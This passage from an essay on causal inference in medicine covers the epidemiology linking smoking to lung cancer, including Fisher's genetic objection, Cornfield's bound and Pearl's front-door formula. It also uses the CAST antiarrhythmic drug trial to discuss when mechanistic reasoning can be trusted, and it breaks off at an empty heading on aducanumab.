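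A study of this kind can't measure risk directly, because the researchers choose how many people without the disease to include. It can give an odds ratio, which for a rare disease is close to the ratio of the risks. Here the odds ratio is (647 ÷ 2) ÷ (622 ÷ 27), or about 14, but this figure is rough because only two of the male cancer patients were non-smokers. Doll and Hill also estimated how the risk varied with the amount smoked, assuming that their London controls smoked as much as other Londoners. They put the risk at about 19 times that of non-smokers for 10 cigarettes a day, 26 times for 20 and 49 times for 35, but called these estimates speculative.

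The interviewers nearly always knew which patients had cancer and where, so they might have unintentionally recorded heavier smoking for the lung cancer patients. But they also wrongly believed that 209 other patients had lung cancer. The smoking they recorded for those patients resembled that of the other patients without lung cancer, which is hard to explain if the interviewers were biased.

Doll and Hill then studied people who were not yet ill. At the end of October 1951 they sent a questionnaire about smoking to the doctors on the British medical register, and then recorded deaths and their causes among those who took part, who numbered more than 40,000. Over the first four and a half years, the annual death rate from lung cancer among men aged 35 and over was 7 per 100,000 for non-smokers and 166 per 100,000 for those who smoked more than 25 cigarettes a day. *Mortality from cancer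 in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2005) reports that 1,052 of 34,439 men in the study died of lung cancer over fifty years.

| Smoking habit | Lung cancer deaths per 100,000 men a year | Multiple of the rate in lifelong non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Lifelong non-smoker | 16.9 | 1 |
| Former cigarette smoker | 68.8 | 4.1 |
| 1–14 cigarettes a day | 130.6 | 7.7 |
| 15–24 cigarettes a day | 233.8 | 13.8 |
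| 25 or more a day | 415.2 | 24.6 |

The rate for all current cigarette smokers was 249.0, nearly 15 times that of lifelong non-smokers. In their 2007 paper, Russo and Williamson repeat a much lower figure, that smokers are 35% more likely to develop lung cancer. The error matters to the argument because a confounder could far more easily explain a ratio of 1.35 than a ratio of 15.

### Fisher's gene

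The best-known sceptic was R. A. Fisher, the statistician and geneticist who had made randomisation a standard part of experiments. In 1957 he suggested that a gene might both incline people to smoke and make them prone to lung cancer. Smokers would then die of lung cancer more often than non-smokers even if cigarettes were harmless. As evidence, he cited data showing that identical twins were more alike in their smoking than fraternal twins.

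Fisher also emphasized an odd result in the 1950 study. If smoke causes lung cancer, inhaling should raise the risk, but 61.6% of the smokers with lung cancer said they inhaled, compared with 67.2% of the smokers among the controls. Doll and Hill had pointed this out themselves. The difference disappeared when they compared the lung cancer patients with all the other patients and allowed for age and sex, but inhaling still had no apparent effect. They suggested waiting until someone knew the size of the smoke particles that carried the harmful substance, since that would affect where in the lungs it settled.

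They had also considered a common cause, but said they couldn't think of one that would lead people to smoke and then give them cancer 20 to 50 years later. That reply was weak now that Fisher had thought of one. A direct test would have needed either a trial that began in youth or pairs of identical twins in which only one smoked. According to *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, it was 1996 before researchers studied such twins and found more lung cancer in the smokers.

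The same paper says that scientists in the 1950s rejected Fisher's hypothesis mainly because of time trends. Lung cancer had become common within a few decades, after smoking did, and a gene can't spread through a population that fast. The trend is therefore strong evidence against a purely genetic explanation, although time trends are usually poor evidence of causes. Doll and Hill noted that lung cancer deaths had risen much faster than tobacco consumption, and declined to infer any simple relationship between the two.

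Many of the doctors later gave up smoking. In *Mortality in relation to smoking*, the 1976 report on the first twenty years, Doll and Richard Peto found that lung cancer had become relatively less common in the group as a whole while other cancers had not. This trend counts against Fisher's genetic explanation, because giving up cigarettes can't change how many people in the group carry a gene. Comparing quitters with smokers would not have settled the matter, because people without the gene might find it easier to quit.

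A modified version of Fisher's idea could still fit the time trends. Perhaps the gene makes people want to smoke and also makes them vulnerable to something new, such as car exhaust. To assess that version, we need to work out how closely the gene would have to be tied to smoking.

### Cornfield's bound

The statistician Jerome Cornfield worked this out in a review that he wrote with five others, Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues' *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959, reprinted 2009). Suppose that smoking has no effect on lung cancer. A share p₁ of smokers and a smaller share p₀ of non-smokers carry the gene. Carriers develop lung cancer with probability r₁ and everyone else with a lower probability r₀, whether or not they smoke. The risk among smokers divided by the risk among non-smokers is then

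RR = [p₁r₁ + (1 − p₁)r₀] / [p₀r₁ + (1 − p₀)r₀].

Dividing the top and bottom by r₀, and writing g for r₁/r₀, gives

RR = [1 + p₁(g − 1)] / [1 + p₀(g − 1)].

A more dangerous gene makes this ratio larger, but the ratio can never exceed p₁/p₀. So to account for the whole association, the gene must be at least RR times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. It must also multiply the risk of cancer by at least RR, because the numerator can't exceed g and the denominator can't be less than 1.

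Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) takes 9 as the risk ratio at issue between Fisher and Cornfield. If 10% of non-smokers carried the gene, at least 90% of smokers would have to carry it to explain that ratio. If 12% of non-smokers carried it, the gene could not explain the ratio even if every smoker carried it. These calculations favor the genetic explanation as much as possible, because they assume that people without the gene never get lung cancer. If the gene instead multiplies the risk by 20 and 5% of non-smokers carry it, 87% of smokers must carry it, more than 17 times the share among non-smokers.

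Later statisticians combined the two requirements. If a is the factor by which the gene is more common among smokers, and g is again its effect on risk, then ag/(a + g − 1) must be at least as large as the observed ratio. *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) gives an example in which the observed ratio is 3. A confounder with a = 5.5 and g = 3.1 passes Cornfield's original tests, since both are above 3. But together they can produce a ratio of at most about 2.2, so the confounder can't explain the association. To explain an observed ratio of 9, a confounder with equal a and g would need both to be about 17.5.

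The doctors' figures are even harder to reconcile with Fisher's hypothesis. If 4% of lifelong non-smokers carried the gene, then it would have to be carried by at least 16% of those who had quit, 31% of the lightest smokers, 55% of the middle group and 98% of the heaviest. The gene would have to determine how many cigarettes a man smoked, not just whether he smoked. The same applies to the modified hypothesis about car exhaust.

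With a ratio of 1.35, the bound would have ruled out very little. A trait found in 40% of non-smokers and 54% of smokers would satisfy it, and many ordinary differences between the two groups are that large. Cornfield's argument shows how closely a gene would have to be tied to smoking to explain the cancer link, but it doesn't prove that no such gene exists, so people still have to judge whether one is credible. Nobody had found a trait tied that closely to smoking, and Fisher's twin data showed only that genes have some influence on who smokes.

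### What laboratories had found by 1964

In 1950 Doll and Hill admitted that they had no evidence about which substance was responsible. The only suspected carcinogen found in tobacco smoke was arsenic, which they thought might come from insecticides sprayed on the crop. Even so, the idea that smoke could cause cancer was not strange. Ernest Kennaway, who took part in the conference that launched their study, had led the laboratory that isolated cancer-causing compounds from coal tar in the 1930s.

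Laboratory evidence grew quickly over the following decade. In 1953 Ernst Wynder, Evarts Graham and Adele Croninger reported that they had painted cigarette tar on the backs of mice for months and that 44% developed skin cancer. Chemists found benzo[a]pyrene and other known carcinogens in the smoke. The pathologist Oscar Auerbach examined people's airways at autopsy and found abnormal cells far more often in smokers, and more of them in heavier smokers.

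This evidence had gaps, however. Results on mouse skin might not apply to lungs, and attempts to give animals lung cancer by making them breathe smoke had largely failed. The amounts of known carcinogens in the tar also seemed too small to explain how strongly it acted on mouse skin. Scientists therefore had evidence for several steps of a mechanism, but had not confirmed the whole mechanism.

In its 1962 report on smoking, the Royal College of Physicians in London considered the possibility of a common cause and concluded that smoking was "a cause, in the ordinary sense, of lung cancer". A committee advising the US Surgeon General reached the same conclusion in a report published by the Public Health Service (1964). *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, a historical study of the committee's reasoning, summarizes the epidemiology. In seven studies that followed people over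 time, smokers died of lung cancer 10.8 times as often as non-smokers. Another 25 studies compared patients with controls, as Doll and Hill had done in 1950, and gave a combined odds ratio of 5.43, although individual results ranged from 0.8 to 35.4.

The committee dismissed two studies by the American Tobacco Company that had found no extra deaths. Those studies compared tobacco workers with the general population, which includes people too ill to work, and had no records of which workers smoked.

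### Hill's nine viewpoints

In 1965 Austin Bradford Hill, Doll's co-author, gave a lecture called *The Environment and Disease* on how to decide whether an association is causal. He listed nine considerations, which he called viewpoints. Epidemiologists still use the list, often as a set of criteria, although Hill said that none of the nine was indispensable. The table applies the viewpoints to smoking and roughly classifies each.

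| Viewpoint | Evidence about smoking | Mainly bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Smokers die of lung cancer about 11 times as often | Difference-making |
| Consistency | 23 of the 25 studies of patients and controls found a significant association | Difference-making |
| Specificity | Smoking is associated with some cancers and not others | Both |
| Temporality | People take up smoking decades before the cancer appears | Both |
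| Biological gradient | Heavier smokers have higher death rates | Both |
| Plausibility | Smoke carries carcinogens into the lungs | Mechanism |
| Coherence | Smokers' airways contain abnormal cells | Mechanism |
| Experiment | Lung cancer becomes rarer when people give up | Difference-making |
| Analogy | Soot and coal tar also cause cancer | Mechanism |

Several of the viewpoints are hard to classify. A gradient is a pattern across many people, so it is evidence that smoking makes a difference. It is also evidence about the mechanism, because one would expect a gradient if some substance in the smoke did the damage. Specificity was a poor guide in this case. In 1950, Doll and Hill found no link between smoking and other cancers, mainly of the stomach and bowel. But over fifty years, the study of doctors linked smoking to eleven kinds of cancer, including stomach cancer. It found no association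 with another thirteen kinds taken together, which caused 638 deaths.

Hill used both kinds of evidence, as supporters of the Russo–Williamson thesis can point out, but his lecture doesn't support their claim that both are needed. He warned against demanding plausibility, because what seems plausible depends on the biology of the day. He thought the mouse experiments and the changes in smokers' airways greatly strengthened the case, but said that a lack of such evidence could not invalidate what epidemiologists had observed in people.

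### Whether smoking is a counterexample

Broadbent takes a similar view in *Inferring causation in epidemiology*. He contrasts a "mechanistic stance", on which researchers must identify a mechanism before inferring a cause, with a "black box stance", on which they can infer causes from population studies and look for the mechanism later. He takes the second label from Richard Peto. In a 1981 report for the US government, Doll and Peto argued that epidemiology could identify many environmental causes of cancer without first finding the mechanisms. Broadbent gives smoking as the best-known case in which waiting for the mechanism could harm public health.

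He also accepts that black boxes have a drawback. Health authorities acted on studies that seemed to show that hormone replacement therapy protected women against heart disease, but later studies found the opposite. Broadbent thinks that finding the mechanism is a good goal for research but a bad method for inferring causes. A well-supported causal claim gives scientists a reason to look for a mechanism and helps them decide where to look.

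In 1996 Mikhail Denissenko and colleagues showed that a breakdown product of benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical in tobacco smoke, attaches to the tumour-suppressing gene p53 at the points where smokers' lung tumours often have mutations. By then, health authorities had been telling people to stop smoking for more than thirty years.

Howick makes the same objection with an older example. Doctors accepted that soot caused cancer of the scrotum in chimney sweeps long before anyone knew of benzo[a]pyrene. Wilde (2022), in *A Dilemma for the Russo–Williamson Thesis*, sets out two ways to defend the thesis against such cases. Its supporters can say that nobody had established the causal claim at the time, perhaps because a genetic common cause was still possible. Or they can say that the population studies had themselves established that some mechanism existed.

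Wilde rejects the first defence by citing the 1962 report, which recommended public education and restrictions on smoking in public places. He argues that such measures would have been inappropriate unless the causal claim was established, since mistaken measures waste money and damage public trust. This isn't very convincing, because Williamson's version of the thesis allows for precautions before a claim is established. A better reply is that the College considered the alternative and then said outright that smoking was a cause.

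Wilde objects to the second defence, saying that population studies give very limited evidence about the details of a mechanism. But Williamson's version doesn't require details, and good enough studies can satisfy it by ruling out other explanations. The second defence works for smoking because Cornfield's bound and the time trends made a hidden common cause implausible, and people started smoking decades before they developed cancer.

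Smoking also supports neither side as clearly as each tends to suggest. After 1953, everyone who followed the debate knew about the mouse experiments, so nobody was judging the epidemiology alone. By the time the epidemiology was overwhelming, the laboratory evidence was substantial too. The clearest test comes from 1950, when Doll and Hill concluded that smoking was an important factor in causing lung cancer but had almost nothing to say about how. They were right, but that doesn't show that their evidence was sufficient at the time. They had their own study of hospital patients, a few smaller studies and a large American one published that year. Cornfield's argument came nine years later.

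### A mechanism that is only plausible

The philosopher Donald Gillies responds by weakening the thesis. As Wilde reports, Gillies holds that researchers need to establish a correlation, but that the mechanism only has to be plausible, meaning that general background knowledge supports it even if nobody has tested it specifically. His example is Doll and Peto's 1976 report. Scientists knew that smoke contains many chemicals, that some of these reach the lungs and that certain chemicals start tumours. Gillies thinks this knowledge made a mechanism plausible and, together with the epidemiology, was enough to establish that smoking causes lung cancer.

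Gillies requires established knowledge to support a plausible mechanism, which excludes stories that are merely appealing, but the requirement is still easy to meet. Kennaway's work on coal tar arguably met it for smoking in 1950, before the mouse experiments. 1976 is also a strange date to choose for a mechanism that was *only* plausible, because Wynder and Auerbach had tested parts of it directly by then. Gillies allows that there may have been enough evidence to establish a mechanism by 1976, but says Doll and Peto didn't need it.

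Wilde argues that supporters of the thesis face a dilemma. If they keep the strong version, they have to deny that smoking is a counterexample. If they adopt Gillies's weaker version, they lose the argument from explanation, one of their main reasons for believing the thesis. According to that argument, causal claims explain by referring to mechanisms that actually exist, so "smoking causes lung cancer" logically implies that a mechanism exists. Wilde also assumes that anyone who has established a claim has established whatever it implies. Anyone who has established that smoking causes lung cancer has therefore also established that there is a mechanism, which Gillies's version denies. Gillies could reply that causal claims don't imply mechanisms, but then it is hard to see why a causal claim should need even a plausible one.

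Wilde's solution comes from a debate about knowledge. Some philosophers hold that you know something only if your evidence guarantees that it is true. This seems to rule out knowing that all emeralds are green, since nobody has examined every emerald. One response is to separate the evidence you need to gain knowledge from the evidence you have afterwards. A large sample of green emeralds is enough for you to learn that all emeralds are green. That fact then becomes part of your evidence, so your evidence now guarantees that it is true.

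Wilde applies the same idea to causes. Researchers can establish that smoking causes lung cancer when a mechanism is merely plausible. In doing so, they also establish that a mechanism exists, because the causal claim implies it. So Gillies is right that researchers need only a plausible mechanism beforehand, even though the strong thesis correctly describes what they have established afterwards.

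It may seem like cheating to get better evidence of a mechanism just by drawing a conclusion. Wilde replies that established theories often go beyond the evidence that first supported them. That is true, and the proposal is consistent, but all of its practical advice comes from Gillies's half. A committee deciding whether to accept a causal claim needs to know what evidence to ask for, and telling it what it will have established once it accepts the claim doesn't help with that. Wilde acknowledges this worry about the strong half and offers the proposal as one option rather than a proof. The proposal is also close to Broadbent's view that we can be entitled to a causal claim before we find the mechanism.

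### Tar and the front-door formula

Under certain conditions, detailed knowledge of a mechanism lets researchers calculate the size of an effect from purely observational data, even when there is an unmeasured confounder. None of these versions of the thesis mentions this use. Judea Pearl published the method in 1995 as the *front-door* formula, and often uses Fisher's gene to explain it.

Suppose the gene influences both smoking and lung cancer, and that nobody can test for it. Suppose also that smoking causes cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs, and that researchers can measure the tar. Let X be smoking, Z tar and Y lung cancer. An invented survey of 2,000 people gives these results.

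| Group | People | Cases of lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers with tar | 900 | 180 (20%) |
| Smokers without tar | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| Non-smokers with tar | 100 | 14 (14%) |
| Non-smokers without tar | 900 | 36 (4%) |

Overall, 19% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers have lung cancer, a gap of 14 percentage points. Some of that gap may be due to the gene. Pearl's method splits the effect of smoking into two steps and estimates each separately.

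The effect of smoking on tar is easy to estimate, because the gene affects tar only by making people smoke. 90% of the smokers have tar, compared with 10% of the non-smokers, and we can attribute that difference to smoking.

The effect of tar on cancer is harder to estimate, because people with tar are mostly smokers, smokers tend to have the gene, and the gene causes cancer. But if we compare smokers only with smokers, and non-smokers only with non-smokers, the gene can't create a false association between tar and cancer. We then average over the two groups, which are equally large here. If everybody had tar, the cancer rate would be 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 14% = 17%. If nobody did, it would be 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 4% = 7%.

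Putting the steps together, if everybody smoked, 90% would have tar and 10% would not, so the cancer rate would be 0.9 × 17% + 0.1 × 7% = 16%. If nobody smoked, it would be 0.1 × 17% + 0.9 × 7% = 8%. Smoking therefore adds 8 percentage points, and the other 6 points of the original gap come from the gene. In Pearl's notation, the calculation is

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) · Σ_x′ P(Y | x′, z) · P(x′),

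where x′ runs over smoking and not smoking.

Because the survey is invented, we can check the answer. Everyone in it has a baseline risk of 2%, the gene adds 10 percentage points, and tar adds another 10. Half the population carry the gene, including 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers. If everybody smoked, the rate would be 2 + 5 + 9 = 16%, and if nobody did, it would be 2 + 5 + 1 = 8%. The formula gives the same two figures without any data on who has the gene.

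The method could also have shown that Fisher was right. If 15% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers had cancer, whether or not they had tar, the same calculation would give a cancer rate of 10% with or without smoking, so smoking would have no effect.

The result depends on several assumptions about the mechanism. The strongest is that all of smoking's effect on cancer goes through tar. If smoking also adds 5 points of risk by some other route, the true effect is 13 points, but the formula still gives 8, and nothing in the survey shows that it is wrong.

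Smoking and tar must also have no unmeasured common cause. Doll and Hill noted that people in cities smoked more than people in the country. City air might also leave tar in the lungs, so living in a city could be such a cause. Among people with the same smoking habits, tar and cancer must have no unmeasured common cause either. A dusty job could violate this condition if the dust damaged the lungs' ability to clear tar and also caused cancer. Finally, the survey has to include some smokers without tar and some non-smokers with it, so that people with and without tar can be compared within each group.

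Researchers can't check most of this with a larger survey of the same kind, so they need chemists and pathologists to tell them what is in the smoke and what it does in the lungs. That is much more information than a plausible mechanism, or good evidence that some mechanism exists, would provide. The first assumption is almost certainly false for real cigarettes, because their smoke also contains carcinogenic gases, such as formaldehyde and butadiene, that are not part of the tar.

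## Heart-rhythm drugs that had a plausible mechanism and raised deaths

The tar calculation gives the wrong answer if smoking also causes cancer by a route that nobody has measured. In the 1980s, doctors made a similar mistake with two drugs for heart attack survivors. Many prescribed the drugs because they knew of one route by which the drugs might save lives. When researchers compared the drugs with a placebo, they found that the drugs more than doubled the death rate.

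### The reasoning behind the drugs

A heart attack damages the heart muscle and the electrical system that coordinates its beating. Many survivors then have extra beats, in which the lower chambers contract too early. Most are harmless, but one can set off ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic quivering that stops the heart from pumping. In the 1980s, 8 to 15% of people who recovered from a heart attack died within a year, about half of them suddenly. Doctors presumed that abnormal rhythms caused most of the sudden deaths.

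The argument for suppressing extra beats with drugs had three links.

| Link | Evidence before the trial |
|---|---|
| Patients with more extra beats are more likely to die | Studies that followed survivors over time |
| The drugs suppress extra beats | A randomised pilot study with a placebo group |
| Suppressing extra beats prevents deaths | No adequate test |

The evidence for the first link was a correlation, which the cardiologist James Maloney reviewed in an editorial, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1989). Frequent extra beats predicted death even after researchers adjusted for how well the heart pumped. But scarring might cause both the extra beats and the fatal rhythms, in which case suppressing the beats would not make the fatal rhythms less likely.

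The second link had much better support. *Relation of baseline characteristics to suppression of ventricular arrhythmias* describes the pilot study, in which 402 patients took one of four drugs and 100 took a placebo. A treatment counted as successful if it cut single extra beats by at least 70% and runs of them by at least 90%. The study was too small to show whether the drugs affected deaths.

Earlier trials of several other rhythm drugs in heart attack survivors had left the third link uncertain. Only beta blockers had reduced deaths, and they may have done so through effects other than suppressing extra beats. Most of the trials of the other drugs were small and had not selected patients with frequent extra beats, so their failure to reduce deaths was weak evidence against the link.

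The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved two of the pilot study's drugs, encainide and flecainide, for life-threatening rhythms and for milder ones that caused symptoms. Maloney says doctors also used them widely to suppress benign extra beats. By April 1989, according to the manufacturers, more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of them.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

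The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute set up a trial to test the third link. Recruitment began at 27 centres in June 1987. Participants had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, had at least six extra beats an hour, and had few or no symptoms.

Doctors first tried encainide, flecainide or a third drug, moricizine, on each patient to find one that suppressed the extra beats. By the end of March 1989 they had enrolled 2,309 patients in this phase and found one for 1,727. Only those patients entered the main comparison, where they were randomly assigned either the drug that had worked for them or a matching placebo. Neither they nor their doctors knew which they received. The second link therefore held, at least at first, for everyone in the comparison.

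The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) covers an average of ten months of follow-up. Of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide, 56 died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%), a relative risk of 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). An independent monitoring board saw these figures in April 1989, and the investigators stopped giving patients the two drugs. The gap was similar in the final count, which Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, reported as 63 deaths on the drugs and 26 on placebo.

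| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients who took them. Most of the extra deaths were from abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent.

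Moricizine had not shown the same harm, so the investigators kept testing it. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992), they changed the protocol to recruit patients who were more likely to have serious rhythm problems. They stopped this second trial early too. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who were not taking it.

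Nobody knows how many people rhythm drugs killed outside the trials. Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, repeats an estimate that they killed more people every year than died in action in the whole Vietnam War. That estimate is far too high for encainide and flecainide in the United States. If all 200,000 users had faced the same extra risk as the patients in the trial, about 11,000 more would have died each year. More than 40,000 Americans died in action in Vietnam. The estimate may include other drugs and other countries.

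### How the drugs killed

A heartbeat spreads from cell to cell as sodium rushes in through channels in the cell membranes. Encainide and flecainide block these channels. Stray signals are then less likely to start, so extra beats become rarer. But the cells also take longer to recover after each beat, and signals travel through them more slowly.

Starmer, Lastra and colleagues (1991), in *Proarrhythmic Response to Sodium Channel Blockade*, used a computer model to show how this could be dangerous. They simulated a strip of heart cells about four centimetres long, sent regular beats along it from one end, and set off an extra beat in the middle at various moments. A very early extra beat died out because the cells on both sides were still recovering, while a late one spread in both directions. Between these was a short "vulnerable window" when only the cells on one side had recovered, so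 the extra beat could spread only one way. In a ring of cells, a one-way signal can keep circulating, which is how some dangerous rhythms begin.

Without a drug, the window lasted 6 milliseconds. With a simulated drug that detached slowly from the sodium channels, it opened about a third of a second later and lasted 38 milliseconds. Blocking the channels caused both changes. The delay is helpful because more of the extra beats come too early to spread, but the longer window is harmful because any beat that does spread is more likely to start a circuit.

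A rough calculation shows how the harm can outweigh the benefit. Suppose a drug removes 80% of a patient's extra beats and the rest fall at random moments. Each remaining beat is 38/6, or about 6.3, times as likely as before to land in the window, so the number landing there is 0.2 × 38/6, or about 1.27, times what it was. The number of dangerous beats rises by 27%, even though the patient has far fewer extra beats overall. With these figures, the drug would have to remove more than 84% of the extra beats to reduce the number of dangerous ones. The figures come from a simulation of a hypothetical drug, so they illustrate the problem but don't estimate the risk to real patients.

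If Starmer and colleagues' explanation is right, drugs that detach quickly should be safer. Encainide and flecainide take 15 to 20 seconds to detach, while moricizine and lidocaine, another sodium-channel blocker, take about a second or less. Lidocaine seems to be safer. Moricizine fits less well because of the deaths in the first two weeks of treatment, although over the longer term the number of deaths and cardiac arrests from abnormal rhythms was similar in the moricizine group (49) and the placebo group (42).

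Later simulations suggest why laboratory tests could miss the danger. *Computational Cardiology* describes simulations by Moreno and colleagues in which flecainide and lidocaine blocked the sodium current in broadly similar ways. Simulations of single cells could not explain why only flecainide tended to cause dangerous rhythms, but larger-scale simulations showed that flecainide produced a wider vulnerable window than lidocaine.

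In *Interaction of ischaemia and encainide/flecainide treatment*, Greenberg, Dwyer and colleagues (1995) used the trial's records to add up sudden deaths and non-fatal signs of ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. The signs they counted were new heart attacks and new or worsening chest pain. The totals were almost identical, 131 on the drugs and 129 on placebo, but 55 of the events on the drugs were fatal, compared with 17 on placebo. The drugs apparently didn't cause more attacks, but made patients less likely to survive them. This agrees with the computer model, in which imitating ischaemia also widened the vulnerable window.

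Akiyama, Pawitan and colleagues (1991), in *Increased risk of death and cardiac arrest from encainide and flecainide*, found that the harm depended on the type of heart attack the patient had had. The drugs multiplied the risk of death or cardiac arrest by 8.7 after a "non-Q-wave" attack, which usually damages less of the thickness of the heart wall, but by only 1.7 after a "Q-wave" attack. Much of the muscle that survives a non-Q-wave attack may still be short of blood, which would fit Greenberg and colleagues' explanation. However, the figure of 8.7 is very imprecise, because only 1.0% of the non-Q-wave patients on placebo, probably about two people, died or had a cardiac arrest.

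Another analysis of the trial found that the extra deaths on encainide and flecainide were as likely to follow heart failure as ischaemia, and identified no specific mechanism. According to *Rate-dependent effects of lidocaine on cardiac dynamics* (2021), it is still unclear why some sodium-channel blockers prevent dangerous rhythms and others cause them. Doctors were right to accept, without knowing why, that encainide and flecainide kill heart attack survivors.

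Flecainide now carries a warning about use after a heart attack, but doctors still prescribe it for atrial fibrillation, a rhythm disorder of the heart's upper chambers. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that doctors have wrongly applied the trial's result to many other heart conditions without direct evidence. If the drug is dangerous mainly during ischaemia, some patients with those conditions could take it safely. To find out, researchers need new trials or a better account of the mechanism.

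### A model with two paths

*Masking* occurs when a cause sets off two mechanisms and one cancels or reverses the effect of the other. A small linear model shows why knowing one of the mechanisms very well doesn't help. Let X be 1 if a patient takes the drug and 0 otherwise. Let M be the number of extra beats an hour, V the heart's vulnerability to them, and Y the risk of death in per cent. Then

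M = m + aX
V = v + cX
Y = k + bM + dV.

Substituting the first two equations into the third shows that taking the drug changes the risk by ab + cd. The drug reduces extra beats, so a is negative, and if extra beats are dangerous, b is positive. This makes ab negative, which is the benefit doctors expected. The drug also raises vulnerability, so c and d are both positive, and cd is the harm.

Suppose the drug cuts extra beats from 10 an hour to 2, and each extra beat an hour adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of death. Then ab = −8 × 0.1 = −0.8. Suppose also that the drug raises V from 0 to 1, which adds 5.5 points, and that the remaining risk k is 2%. The risk of death is then 2 + 1 = 3.0% without the drug and 2 + 0.2 + 5.5 = 7.7% with it. These totals match the death rates in the *Preliminary report*, but the split between the two paths is invented.

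Doctors could have measured a and b perfectly and still not known whether the drug saved lives, because that depends on whether cd is above or below 0.8. If cd were exactly 0.8, a trial would show no average effect even though both mechanisms were operating.

The trial has the opposite limitation, because it measured only the sum, ab + cd = 4.7 percentage points. The sum would be the same if extra beats were harmless (b = 0) and the other path added 4.7 points. So the trial refuted the claim that these drugs save lives, but not the claim that extra beats can kill. Testing that second claim would require a way to suppress the beats without also making the heart more vulnerable.

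The model is simpler than Starmer and colleagues' simulation because it adds the two paths together. In the simulation, a wide window is dangerous only if an extra beat falls in it. Both support the same lesson about measuring only one path.

Extra beats were a *surrogate outcome*, something researchers measure in place of the outcome that matters to patients. Surrogates save time. A portable recorder can count a patient's extra beats in a day, but comparing deaths took more than a thousand patients and many months. Judging a drug by a surrogate means assuming that cd is zero, or at least too small to matter. The tar calculation relied on the same kind of assumption. A strong correlation between the surrogate and death doesn't justify it, because the correlation doesn't show what else the drug does.

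### When a mechanism is good evidence

Howick uses the rhythm drugs to argue that reasoning from mechanisms often fails, but he thinks it can succeed under two conditions. First, researchers must have identified the mechanisms that link the treatment to an outcome patients care about, such as feeling better or living longer, and established how those mechanisms behave when someone intervenes. Second, the reasoning must account for the mechanisms being complex and probabilistic.

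The rhythm drugs failed the first condition because nobody had established how the whole heart would respond to them. Howick's example of reasoning that passes is the use of radiotherapy to treat large goitres, swellings of the thyroid gland that can press on the windpipe. Comparative studies had shown that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and rarely does serious harm. Anyone who knows how breathing works can infer that shrinking the obstruction will make breathing easier. Researchers ran a trial anyway, which confirmed the inference, and Howick questions whether the trial was ethical.

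The goitre case is convincing, but it still depends on comparative studies for the evidence that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and has no serious side effects. Reasoning about the mechanism had to cover only the short step from a wider windpipe to easier breathing. For a drug that circulates through the whole body, ruling out side effects is usually the hardest part. Howick cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are meant to treat.

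According to the philosopher Miriam Solomon, people overlook such gaps because accounts of mechanisms are usually incomplete but often give "an illusion of a complete, often linear, narrative" (quoted in Wilde 2023, *The EBM+ movement*). Other mechanisms may underlie the known ones, operate alongside them or take them over. Each step in the argument for the rhythm drugs led naturally to the next, and nothing in the argument indicated that a second path was missing.

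Wilde separates this problem from story-telling, in which people accept a false account because it is gripping, as they did with the old advice to lay babies on their fronts. The mechanism that doctors had in mind for the rhythm drugs, by contrast, was at least partly real. Checking the known steps more carefully would have made the doctors more confident but would not have corrected their mistake.

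Solomon's own example is oestrogen, which doctors expected to prevent heart deaths because it lowers fats in the blood. *Reinforced reasoning in medicine* replies that such a prediction should rest on evidence of the underlying mechanisms. That is a fair requirement, but oestrogen might well have met it. Early studies of hormone replacement therapy also favoured it. One that Howick describes followed 2,656 women who took the hormones and 3,437 who did not. The women who did not take hormones were also more likely to be murdered, which suggests that the groups differed in other ways. A large randomised trial later pointed to harm, at least in women over 60. Two weak kinds of evidence can agree and both be wrong, and Howick concludes that the quality of evidence matters more than the quantity.

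Much of the dispute arises from an ambiguity in the term "mechanistic evidence". *The use of mechanistic evidence in drug approval* (2018) distinguishes evidence *for* a mechanism, which indicates that it exists or how it works, from evidence *from* a mechanism, where researchers assume the mechanism and infer something else from it. Howick's criticism concerns inferences from mechanisms. Williamson told him that they were talking at cross-purposes, because the Russo–Williamson thesis requires evidence for mechanisms. Howick replied that he couldn't see how a randomised trial could supply such evidence without circularity.

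In 1987 there was good evidence for a mechanism by which the drugs suppressed extra beats, but not for one by which they prolonged lives. Doctors presumed that the second mechanism existed and reasoned from it. Under the thesis, they would not have been justified in concluding that the drugs worked, because nobody had established a correlation between taking them and surviving. The case therefore counts against relying on mechanisms alone, but it isn't a counterexample to the thesis.

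Supporters of Evidential Pluralism have also proposed standards for reasoning from mechanisms. *The use of mechanistic reasoning in assessing coronavirus interventions* (2020) recommends demonstrating each feature of a mechanism in different tissues and species. It also recommends showing that strengthening the mechanism changes the outcome, that blocking it does too, and that it responds to realistic doses. These tests would show when a proposed mechanism is only a plausible story, but they would help less with masking, because researchers can apply them only to mechanisms they have already thought of. Dragulinescu (2016), in *Mechanisms and Difference-Making*, argues that evidence for a mechanism should include whether it makes a difference and under which conditions, which for the rhythm drugs would have meant counting deaths.

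### Aducanumab

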